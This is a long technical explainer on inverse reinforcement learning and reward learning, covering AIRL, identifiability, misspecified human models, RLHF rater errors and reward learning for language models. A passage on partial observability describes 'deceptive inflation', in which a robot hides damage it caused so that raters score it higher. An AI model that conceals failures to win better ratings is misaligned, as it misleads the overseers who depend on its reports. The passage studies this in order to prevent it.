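Suppose the courier can reach the customer by a bridge or by a longer ring road. The true reward depends only on where the courier is. It is −1 for a step at the depot or on the bridge, −3 for a step on the ring road, and 0 at the customer. Without discounting, the trip totals −2 by bridge and −4 by ring road. The highest total the courier can achieve is −2 from the depot, −1 from the bridge, −3 from the ring road and 0 from the customer. Using these values as $\Phi$ gives the shaped reward in the last column.

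| Where the courier is, and the action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot, take the bridge | −1 | 0 |
| Depot, take the ring road | −1 | −2 |
| Bridge, drive on | −1 | 0 |
| Ring road, drive on | −3 | 0 |

Under the shaped reward, the trips total 0 and −2. Both totals are 2 higher than before, so the bridge is still better by the same margin. A courier who always takes the best route therefore behaves the same way under either reward.

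When the bridge closes, a courier who tries to cross it ends up back at the depot. Under the true reward, each attempt gives −1, so the courier should take the ring road. Under the shaped reward, an attempt gives 0 and the ring road gives −2, so under the optimal policy the courier keeps trying the closed bridge forever and never delivers the parcel.

This is consistent with the shaping theorem. If the learner recalculated the shaping term from where the courier actually ends up, a failed attempt would again carry a penalty of 1, and the ring road would be best. But the table ties the shaping to the action, so the courier gets credit for reaching a bridge that is inaccessible. As Fu and colleagues point out, such a reward stops being a shaped version of the true reward once an action leads somewhere new.

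### AIRL's shaping term

Fu and colleagues deal with this by splitting $f$, the trainable part of AIRL's discriminator, into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The reward $g$ takes only the current state as input, so it cannot reward an action based on the state it leads to. The second network, $h$, learns the shaping. After training, the engineer keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

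They prove that, if AIRL reaches its optimum, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the optimal value function plus a constant. The theorem has three conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The environment is "decomposable", which means that all its states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

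The proof starts from the fact that $f$ converges to the demonstrator's advantage, which in this setting is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. This has the same form as the split above, and the third condition ensures that the terms in $s'$ and the terms in $s$ match separately.

The bridge example does not meet the third condition. The depot leads to the bridge or the ring road, so those two are linked, but nothing links them to the depot or the customer. Every trip includes one step at the depot and one on the bridge or ring road, so shifting 2 units of reward from the bridge and ring road to the depot leaves every trip's total unchanged. The depot then gets +1, the bridge −3 and the ring road −5. These rewards depend only on the state and fit every trip, but once the bridge closes, each failed attempt earns 1. If the courier could also wait at any point, all the states would be linked, and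 we could infer the reward for a step at the depot from how often the courier waits there.

The leftover constant in the reward is harmless only if the learner keeps receiving it after the trip ends. Otherwise, a positive constant favours long trips, as GAIL's positive reward does, and a negative constant favours short ones.

Fu and colleagues also prove that a reward must depend only on the state if it is to work under all possible dynamics. But this restriction can hurt when the true reward depends on actions, for example by penalizing energy use. In plain imitation on Half-Cheetah, restricting AIRL to a state-only reward halved its score to 892, which is worse than a random policy.

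### Moved walls and missing legs

Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. In small random tasks with 16 states, a reward that depended only on the state matched the true one up to a constant and gave optimal behaviour after they changed the transitions. A reward that also depended on the action gave behaviour only slightly better than random.

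In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze. The way round the wall was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The other learned rewards favoured the old, now-blocked path, much as the shaped reward favoured the closed bridge.

The hardest test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Fu and colleagues learned the reward from demonstrations of the intact robot running, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Scores are averages over five runs.

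| What the researchers transferred to the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (new policy trained on the true reward) | 315.5 |
| AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn round to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that nobody had demonstrated. GAIL's policy, which ran almost perfectly on four legs, did not move forwards at all. This is good evidence that a reward can transfer when a copied policy can't. However, TRPO trained the policies in the first two rows, so the large gap between those rows comes from the learned reward, which was either inaccurate or hard to optimise.

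These difficulties arise partly because the reward network keeps adapting to the current policy and can forget what it learned from earlier ones. A new policy trained from scratch may then get poor guidance. Fu and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations.

### Repairs to the theorem and the algorithm

Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had not stated precisely what role actions play in the third condition. Suppose the courier has only one action, which leads at random to one of the other states. All states are linked, but the courier has no choices that could reveal its preferences. The corrected theorem by Cao and colleagues covers uncertain outcomes if each state has at least as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. If this holds, or if every action's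 outcome is certain, the data identify a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked.

They also derive a test of the first condition. A state-only reward can explain the demonstrator's policy only if a set of linear equations has a solution. There is one equation for each state and action but only one unknown per state, so a policy driven by penalties on actions will usually fail the test. An engineer who can estimate the transitions could therefore check the assumption before relying on AIRL's theorem.

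Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different condition. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the demonstrator's policy, and $I$ the identity matrix. They require $P - I$ to have rank one less than the number of states, the highest rank possible. To show that linked states aren't enough, they give an example where a middle state leads to itself or to either of two states that lead only to themselves, each with probability one third. All three states are linked, but the rank is 1 instead of 2.

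This condition can still give the wrong answer, because $P$ combines random transitions with the courier's choices. If the courier chooses among those three outcomes, the reward is identifiable by Cao and colleagues' theorem, even though the rank is too low. Conversely, three junctions on a one-way loop with a single exit each give full rank, but the courier's route reveals nothing about the reward because there are no choices to make.

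Zhang and colleagues' practical advice is more useful, and it is one of the few arguments for PPO in particular. Soft actor-critic imitates faster than PPO inside AIRL, but it adds an entropy bonus of its own, although AIRL's reward already includes the policy's log-probability. They prove that if the demonstrator maximises plain reward and the learner reproduces that behaviour under soft actor-critic, the recovered reward contains an extra term:

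$$\gamma\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a' \mid s')\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the entropy bonus. The term depends on where each action leads, so it ties the reward to the training environment. PPO without an entropy bonus doesn't add the term. The proof would not apply to a demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy model, which AIRL assumes.

They therefore recommend learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with soft actor-critic, which explores more. This combination performed almost as well as training on the true reward in five tests: three pairs of mazes and two altered ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. Rewards learned with soft actor-critic transferred poorly in all five. Using PPO for both stages gave comparable results only in the simplest maze. Soft actor-critic was therefore worse at recovering a reward even though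 it is better at imitation, which imitation scores alone would not have shown.

### Watching the demonstrator under different conditions

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state narrows down which rewards fit the demonstrations, and demonstrations from agents with different discount factors can remove some of the same ambiguity. Suppose route A pays a courier $x$ more than route B immediately, while B leads to a tip of $z$ one step later. Under the maximum-entropy model, the log-odds of choosing A are $x - \gamma z$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A courier with a discount factor of 0.5 takes A 62 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.5. This fits both $x = 0.5$ with no tip and $x = 1.5$ with a tip of 2. A second courier has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.9, and takes A 43 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of −0.3. Only $x = 1.5$ and $z = 2$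 fit both couriers.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two demonstrators share a reward but differ enough in their discount factors or in where their actions lead, their policies together identify the reward up to a constant. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the two policies give $nk$ equations for the $2n$ unknown state values, so tasks with several actions usually supply enough equations. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to more demonstrators.

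A known deadline can also separate the two motives. Just before the deadline, the courier has no later decision to prepare for, so the courier's choices reflect the immediate reward and any final reward. Earlier choices then show how much the courier values getting from one place to another. This works only if the immediate reward stays the same throughout the task, the final reward is known, and the available actions can lead to enough different mixtures of states.

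These results assume that the observer knows the discount factors and transitions exactly. If the two environments are nearly alike, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward. It is also hard to be sure that two people have the same reward. In 2026, Rawat and Rust still listed identification as an unsolved problem that IRL shares with econometrics.

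### What demonstrations and comparisons each leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function would leave each kind of data unchanged. It assumes unlimited data and people who behave exactly as modelled, and it lets the reward depend on the current state, the action and the next state. In every row of the table, the data also cannot determine the rewards for events that cannot happen in the training environment.

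| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Actions of a perfectly optimal demonstrator | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Actions of a maximum-entropy demonstrator | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping, if the potential is the same in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of excerpts of any length | Nothing else |
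| Error-free comparisons of excerpts | At least the scale, and in some tasks everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

In this theory, comparisons of excerpts provide the most information about the reward. The judge can compare a single step with an empty excerpt, whose total reward is zero, so the log-odds of preferring the step equal its reward. In practice, annotators don't compare clips with empty excerpts, so their comparisons provide less information. For instance, if all clips have the same length, adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change the choice probabilities.

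Noisy comparisons give more information about the reward than error-free ones, which show only which option is better. In the Bradley-Terry model, a judge makes fewer mistakes when the reward difference is larger, so the size of the difference can be inferred from how often the judge errs. This benefit depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

For a language model writing plain text, maximum-entropy demonstrations and noisy comparisons both determine each response's total reward, up to a constant for each prompt, which also cancels in DPO. Neither determines how that total is divided among the tokens. Since only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial response, any two ways of dividing the same total differ only by shaping.

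### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

If the goal is an optimal policy for the environment the data came from, most of this ambiguity doesn't matter. Skalse and colleagues show that every type of data in the table is enough to find such a policy, except error-free comparisons, which can fail when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose every trip is a single step and a judge always ranks A over B over C. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 3, 2 and 0. A road that leads to A half the time and to C otherwise is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better than B under the first set of rewards and worse under the second.

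Using the reward in a changed environment is much riskier. Suppose the courier's bridge is open nine mornings in ten, and the reward is 0 for getting onto it and −1 for having to turn back. Trying the bridge is then worth −0.1 on average. A reward of −1 for getting onto the bridge and +8 for turning back has the same average, so it leads to the same behaviour and no number of demonstrations can rule it out. When the bridge closes for good, each attempt gets −1 under the first reward and +8 under the second.

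Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the transitions change. If an action's outcome probabilities are different in the new environment, then for any number, some reward fits the demonstrations perfectly and gives that action that number as its average reward. Noisy comparisons of excerpts would expose the +8, because a judge who sees the two outcomes side by side will usually prefer the open bridge. The comparisons can't expose it if the bridge never closed during training, because no excerpt then shows a courier turning back.

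This result holds only if the reward can vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, moving it between outcomes in this way is impossible, though shaping may remain, as in the closed-bridge table. AIRL's state-only reward also removes most shaping. These restrictions help only if the demonstrator's reward satisfies them, and the demonstrations may fit a wrong restriction just as well as a correct one.

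Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data always narrows the possible rewards more than either source alone, provided each rules out rewards that the other allows. However, they find that most sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward within one environment, so they expect collecting data in several environments to help more. For the courier, a few trips recorded while the bridge is closed would help more than any number recorded while it is open.

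## When people do not behave as the model assumes

A few trips recorded while the bridge is closed narrow down the reward only if the courier reacts to the closure as the model predicts. IRL assumes that people are exponentially more likely to choose better trajectories, and RLHF assumes the same about a rater choosing between two outputs. But people are forgetful, impatient and overconfident, and these failings cause systematic errors rather than random ones. Even so, Rawat and Rust describe both IRL and its counterpart in economics as inferring preferences on the assumption that people are rational.

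### Reward or irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer without the model's assumption about how people behave. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including the person's skill, biases and mistakes. If the planner is unknown, any reward function can explain any behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour.

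Suppose a courier takes route A on every trip. The courier could be a perfect maximiser with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for the other routes, or a perfect minimiser, who always picks the worst route, with a reward of −1 for A and 0 for the others. Both explanations predict every trip correctly, but a robot that maximises the second reward function will never take route A. The same problem arises for the courier who splits trips 70/20/10, since all three explanations in the table predict that split exactly.

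| Explanation | Rewards (A, B, C) | Route for a robot that maximises the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The courier favours high rewards | 1.07, −0.19, −0.88 | A |
| The courier favours low rewards | −1.07, 0.19, 0.88 | C |
| The courier follows a habit and ignores rewards | 0, 0, 0 | Any |

Recording the courier in new environments reduces the ambiguity that shaping causes, but it doesn't help distinguish a maximiser of a reward from a minimiser of its negative, because both switch to the same route when the bridge closes.

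Hedging doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that whatever policy a robot follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. With two routes and rewards between −1 and 1, a robot that always takes the same route can earn 2 less per trip than it would on the better route, and a robot that chooses by tossing a coin can still earn 1 less on average.

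### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue as follows:

1. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the behaviour, and this takes only a short piece of code. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
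2. Some absurd explanations are almost that short. One is a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the behaviour. Another is a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner a minimiser adds almost nothing to the length. A sensible explanation is therefore about as simple as one with the opposite reward.

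They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it must separate preference from bias in every choice. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of behaviour only has to give the prices people offered, but a sensible explanation must also give the prices they would have offered without the bias. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture. The rest of the argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation the shortest.

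The argument also applies to physics. A single law that generates the whole history of the universe, with no separate initial conditions, could be almost as short as the usual account. This does little harm there because both accounts predict the same events, but a robot that optimises an inferred reward needs the right reward as well as the right predictions.

Paul Christiano, who led the backflip experiments, argues in the post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that nobody knows how to work out what a person wants, even with unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Better prediction doesn't help, because a perfect predictor only gives a perfect copy of the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, a system needs a model of which actions are mistakes, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".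 He accepts that simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would be good enough for designing a city.

### How much do we have to assume?

People routinely infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. Critics reply that engineers can build the same assumptions into an algorithm, and that modest assumptions may be enough.

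One modest assumption is that people do better than chance at getting what they want. Choosing routes at random gives an average reward of 0, while the courier's average reward is 0.62 in the first row of the table, −0.62 in the second and 0 in the third. The assumption therefore rules out the second and third rows. However, the post *practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* lists another very simple explanation, that people are always fully rational. This explanation easily satisfies the assumption, yet it implies that a courier who misses a deadline wanted to miss it.

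To reject it, engineers have to decide which actions are mistakes, and people disagree about that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which participants disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn the planner from data. They simulated 12 demonstrators in small grid worlds. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half also acted noisily. They then planned optimally for each inferred reward and measured how much of the possible true reward those plans earned.

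| How the learner models the demonstrator | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal planner | 67.0% |
| Assumes a noisily rational planner | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. When the demonstrator was optimal, the learner that started from scratch predicted 72.4 per cent of actions in new grids, compared with 63.6 per cent for the one that started from an optimal planner. Yet the reward learned from scratch was nearly useless. Starting near optimality, a modest assumption, was enough to fix this.

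Shah and colleagues are nevertheless cautious about learning a demonstrator's biases, because neural networks plan imprecisely. In their tests, none of which used human demonstrators, an exact planner earned 98.1 per cent of the possible reward with an optimal demonstrator, while learned planners earned less than 90 per cent. The exact planner also did better with most of the noise-free biased demonstrators, although it assumed no bias. But it earned only 8.7 per cent with an unbiased, noisy demonstrator, so it isn't a safe alternative.

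### Which errors are harmless?

No model of human behaviour is exact, so in practice it matters how much error in the model inverse reinforcement learning can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for the standard models, assuming unlimited data. They find no error that the algorithm is certain to tolerate if it assumes that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal.

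The Boltzmann-rational model is much more robust to such errors. It assumes that an action's probability rises exponentially with its value, given optimal behaviour afterwards. The inferred reward then has the right optimal policy as long as the demonstrator takes the best action most often in every state. Suppose route A is best, followed by B and then C, but a bias leads the courier to take them on 70%, 10% and 20% of trips. The inferred reward wrongly ranks C above B, but a robot that maximises it still takes A.

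Ranking all policies correctly is harder than identifying the optimal one. The Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models guarantee a correct ranking only if their sole error is in how consistent they assume the demonstrator to be. The maximum causal entropy model, on which AIRL is based, also tolerates less error in its assumptions when identifying the optimal policy, because it assumes that demonstrators favour actions that keep many options open, even when those actions are not the best.

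None of these models is robust to errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an arbitrarily small error of this kind can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. In 2022 they had presumed that such small errors would do little damage.

When large rewards nearly cancel, a small error in the assumed discount factor can change which route looks better. Suppose route A pays the courier 90.5 more than B immediately, while B leads to a tip of 100 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the tip is worth 90 now, so A is better by 0.5 and the courier takes it 62 per cent of the time. A learner that is given the tip's value but uses a discount factor of 0.89 infers that A pays only 89.5 more. With the courier's real discount factor, the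 inferred reward makes B better by 0.5. If the tip were 2, the same error would change the estimate by only 0.02.

Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. A courier who prefers A to B by 0.001 takes A on 50.025 per cent of trips, and one with the opposite preference takes it on 49.975 per cent. Telling them apart reliably would take about 16 million trips. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the scale of rewards, so it treats confusing the two preferences as the largest possible error. This mistake matters little if the courier is almost indifferent, but it may matter a lot if the choices look random because the courier wasn't paying attention.

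Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also find that tiny errors in the human model can be disastrous in the worst case, but their example needs a demonstrator who deviates from the model at exactly the recorded actions. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the KL divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed one. Roughly, this condition means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive.

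The researchers also tested this with ten volunteers playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The volunteers handled gravity badly and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made their assumed model more like the volunteers' play, their estimate of the volunteers' goals steadily improved.

These results are compatible because the only unknown in Lunar Lander was the pad's position, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including ones with large terms that nearly cancel. A neural-network reward is closer to their case, unless its design or training rules out such functions.

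### Useful biases

Irrational behaviour can reveal more about a reward than rational behaviour, if the learner models it correctly. For example, if a courier always takes the best of three routes, the learner can't tell how the other two compare. Occasional trips on those two routes would provide evidence.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses a simulated driver to show that short-sighted behaviour can reveal more about a person's reward function than far-sighted behaviour. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in the same way whether they care a lot or a little about speed. A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake, but only if they care enough about speed. Identifying the correct reward function among four possibilities with certainty takes 1.39 nats of information. The short-sighted driver's behaviour supplied 0.70 nats, compared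 with 0.004 for the driver who planned further ahead.

This requires knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated biased demonstrators as noisily rational, the inference could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often good enough. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model people as planning a little, acting and then planning again. This makes it possible to infer people's goals even from actions that fail.

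### Raters make mistakes too

RLHF avoids part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by collecting explicit judgements. A reversed reward would fit the data equally well if raters always picked the worse output, but this is implausible because they are told to pick the better one. They can still make subtler errors.

Careless errors are fairly harmless. Suppose a dispatcher would normally choose A over B 77.8 per cent of the time, but answers a fifth of the questions at random. The rate drops to 72.2 per cent and the fitted difference in reward falls from 1.25 to 0.96, but A still gets the higher reward. Consistent errors are worse. If the dispatcher doesn't know that A has stairs, more comparisons only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

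Pooling raters causes a different problem, because a single reward function may not describe any of them. Suppose a third of dispatchers rank the routes A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three routes the same score, which suggests indifference although every dispatcher has a clear preference. Pooling demonstrations can cause a similar error in IRL. As Hong and colleagues point out, reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

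Raters also may not see everything the system did. Lang and colleagues analysed this case in 2024. In their model, a rater who sees observations $o_1$ and $o_2$ compares what each trajectory is probably worth:

$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[R(\tau) \mid o_1] - \mathbb{E}[R(\tau) \mid o_2]\big)$$

The averages depend on the rater's own beliefs about what happened out of sight.

Suppose an intact parcel is worth 1 and a damaged one −1. A careful robot damages 5 per cent of parcels and reports the damage, so its average reward is 0.90. A careless robot damages 20 per cent and reports nothing, so its average reward is 0.60. If the dispatcher assumes that a parcel is intact unless damage is reported, the careless robot appears to earn 1.00, and RLHF will favour it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which a system wastes effort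 making its good behaviour visible, for example by stopping at every junction to photograph the parcel. They prove that if the policy RLHF favours is worse than the best one, that policy has at least one of these faults.

Modelling the rater's beliefs can help. A learner that models how the dispatcher interprets silence can treat the high rating as the value of an intact parcel, rather than of a silent delivery. Nobody can write down a rater's beliefs about every possible trajectory, but modelling beliefs about a few features, such as speed and damage, may be feasible.

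IRL doesn't reward a system for impressing a rater, but it is similarly limited by missing information. If the recordings omit damage, a discriminator can't distinguish a careless robot from a careful demonstrator.

### Demonstrating in order to teach

So far the courier has been doing a job while the learner watches. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a robot play a game with a shared reward that only the person knows. The person then has a reason to choose actions that help the robot learn, even if other actions would give a higher immediate reward.

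Suppose the courier makes one trip while a robot watches, and the robot then makes 100 trips alone. Route A is worth $w$ and route C is worth $1 - w$, where $w$ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the courier knows. Route B is worth 0.50 to the courier but 0.55 to the robot, which handles it better. If $w$ is 0.52, A is the courier's best route. But a robot that sees the courier take A, and assumes optimal behaviour, learns only that $w$ is above 0.5. It then takes A on every trip, for a total of 52.52 including the courier's trip. If the courier instead takes B, which is worth 0.02 less on that first trip, the robot can infer that $w$ is near 0.5 and take B as well, for a total of 55.50, almost 3 more than with A.

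Chan and colleagues note that the highest-reward behaviour is generally not the most informative, and suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate. RLHF raters are already in the position of teachers, because their choices serve only to inform the learner.

Cooperative IRL still needs a model of the person, which must now include how people teach. Last year's delivery logs don't fit such a model, because nobody made those trips to teach a robot. If the courier took B only because A was closed that morning, a robot that assumes the trip was a lesson will conclude that $w$ is near 0.5 and take B on all 100 trips, even if $w$ is 0.9.

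## Learning rewards from demonstrations for language models

Language models are often trained on demonstrations that a person or a stronger model wrote for that purpose. Engineers normally use these demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Since 2024, several groups have instead inferred a reward from them and used it to train a model or to choose among its outputs.

A method can produce better outputs without recovering a reward. GAIL, for example, imitates well but leaves no usable reward. A harder test is whether the reward can train a new policy or judge performance on a task it was not learned from. Fu and colleagues ran this kind of test with their disabled ant, but few of the language-model experiments are as demanding.

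### What changes when the trajectory is a text

Because the transitions in plain text are known, the learner can try out responses freely. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) point out in *Inverse-RLignment* that a fixed set of demonstrations is therefore enough for IRL, since nobody has to grade the learner's responses.

The policy also starts from a pretrained model rather than from random weights. With a KL penalty towards a reference policy, the inferred reward has the form of DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_E/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. This reward describes how the demonstrator differs from the reference policy, which limits its reuse with other reference policies. For example, if the reference splits trips 50/30/20 between the three routes and the courier splits them 70/20/10, the inferred rewards with $\beta = 1$ are 0.34, −0.41 and −0.69. If an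 engineer gives these rewards to a policy whose reference takes each route equally often, the best split is 55/26/19. The new policy does not match the courier's split because the reward leaves out the route preferences built into the first reference.

The last change is that the discriminator can rely on style instead of the quality of the answer. In most robot experiments the demonstrator and the learner have the same body, but text written by a person or by GPT-4 differs from a small model's text in phrasing, layout and length. A discriminator can use these differences to separate the two almost perfectly, and the policy then earns reward for copying the style.

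### A classifier trained once

Sun and van der Schaar avoid the alternating loop, which they consider unstable and compute-intensive for language models. They train one classifier, keep it fixed, and use $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as the reward. They mainly ask which texts the classifier should compare.

Sun and van der Schaar use the SFT model's responses as positive examples and the initial model's responses as negative ones. Both sets come from the same network before and after fine-tuning, so they share many stylistic features, and the demonstrations influence the classifier only through SFT. The more obvious choice, comparing demonstrations with the initial model's responses, risks the style problem. Comparing demonstrations with the SFT model's responses should be worse still, because the two are closer in quality and most of the remaining difference is style.

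They tested this on prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, using demonstrations written by GPT-4. They trained GPT-2 for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness. The SFT model generated several responses to each prompt, and the classifier selected the one with the highest reward. The table shows how GPT-4 judged the selected responses.

| Task and opponent | Win | Tie | Loss |
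|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, against the SFT model | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmless, against picks by a reward model trained on comparisons | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpful, against the SFT model | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpful, against picks by a reward model trained on comparisons | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

A reward from demonstrations thus did about as well as one from human comparisons. However, GPT-4 was both the demonstrator and the judge, which may have favoured the reward learned from its own answers. Separate reward models gave a similar ranking. Sun and van der Schaar used the classifier only to choose among outputs of the SFT model, which had supplied its positive examples. They did not train a policy on it.

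### A reward without a classifier

An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of SFT and initial responses would output a reward of exactly $\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)$. The classifier is unnecessary because the two models can compute these probabilities. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference directly as the reward. This is the formula above, with the SFT model replacing the demonstrator and the pretrained model as the reference.

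Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, hold the reward fixed, and continue training the SFT model with PPO. If the PPO step used the pretrained model as its reference with $\beta = 1$, the best policy would be the SFT model. Instead, they start from the SFT model and penalise distance from it, which moves the best policy further from the pretrained model, just as RLHF pushed the courier's clone further towards route A. They used very low learning rates, so their policies probably stayed well short of this optimum.

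PPO can also use prompts that nobody has written an answer for. In the main experiments, SFT used a mixture of 326,000 instruction examples, and PPO used prompts from a different dataset. For Mistral-7B, the average over four benchmarks rose from 30.0 after SFT to 32.4 after PPO. Training with SFT for six epochs instead of two lowered the average to 24.2, and SPIN reached 28.3.

The results for Llama 3 8B were more mixed. Its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 28.4 to 41.5, while PPO with a public reward model trained on preferences reached 31.1. But its score with step-by-step reasoning on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 25.7 to 18.3.

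The reward carried over to new prompts, which is a modest form of reuse, but it was used to train only the model it came from. Zhang and colleagues warn that it generalises poorly if the SFT model has overfitted or the pretrained model is weak. They also report that assigning the reward token by token caused response length to degenerate.

### Alternating with PPO

A fixed reward cannot be corrected as the policy changes. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, return to alternating between policy and reward updates. In each round, they optimise the policy under a KL penalty, pair each demonstration with a fresh response from the policy, and train the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss as though a person had preferred the demonstration.

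In their first experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts from 10,000 summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model. With PPO as the optimiser, its win rate against the larger model rose from 24 per cent after SFT to 33 per cent. The reward model also got better at predicting human comparisons, which it was not trained on.

The second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, dialogues from the UltraChat dataset, and online DPO in place of PPO. Zeng and colleagues tested the learned reward on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Average accuracy was 69.8 per cent after two rounds, compared with 55.9 for the starting model and 38.9 for the reward implicit in SPIN's policy. But accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62.2 to 48.9 per cent, which is close to chance. Demonstrations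 of helpful conversation probably provide little information about when to refuse.

These tests were harder than choosing among outputs from the reward's own policy, because the reward had to score texts by other writers. Zeng and colleagues did not use the reward to train a second policy.

### R-AIRL: rewarding the steps of an argument

Fanconi and colleagues call their method reasoning adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (R-AIRL). Their critic scores individual tokens, so its scores can show where an argument goes wrong as well as whether the answer is good.

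To stop the critic from learning style, they include text by the policy and text in the demonstrator's style among both the positive and negative examples, rather than simply labelling demonstrations as good and the policy's responses as bad. The positive examples are the demonstrations and any policy responses that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are policy responses that reach a different answer and demonstrations with deliberate errors. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the errors are flipped arithmetic signs, altered numbers and swapped answers. For the other tasks, a language model wrote plausible arguments for the wrong options.

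A 3-billion-parameter model scored 31 per cent on GSM8K when the critic learned only to separate demonstrations from the policy's responses, and 56 per cent when the critic's labels depended on the answer. Adding corrupted demonstrations hardly changed the policy's accuracy, but it made the reward follow correctness more closely and formatting less closely.

Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Train the critic alone for 250 steps, so that its first rewards are not arbitrary.
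2. Sample eight responses to each prompt from the current policy and sort them into positive and negative examples.
3. Update the critic three times, drawing examples from the 50 most recent batches.
4. Turn the critic's output for each token into a reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, and clip extreme values.
5. Average the rewards over each response, compare the averages within the group as in GRPO, and update the policy with PPO's clipped loss.
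6. Return to step 2.

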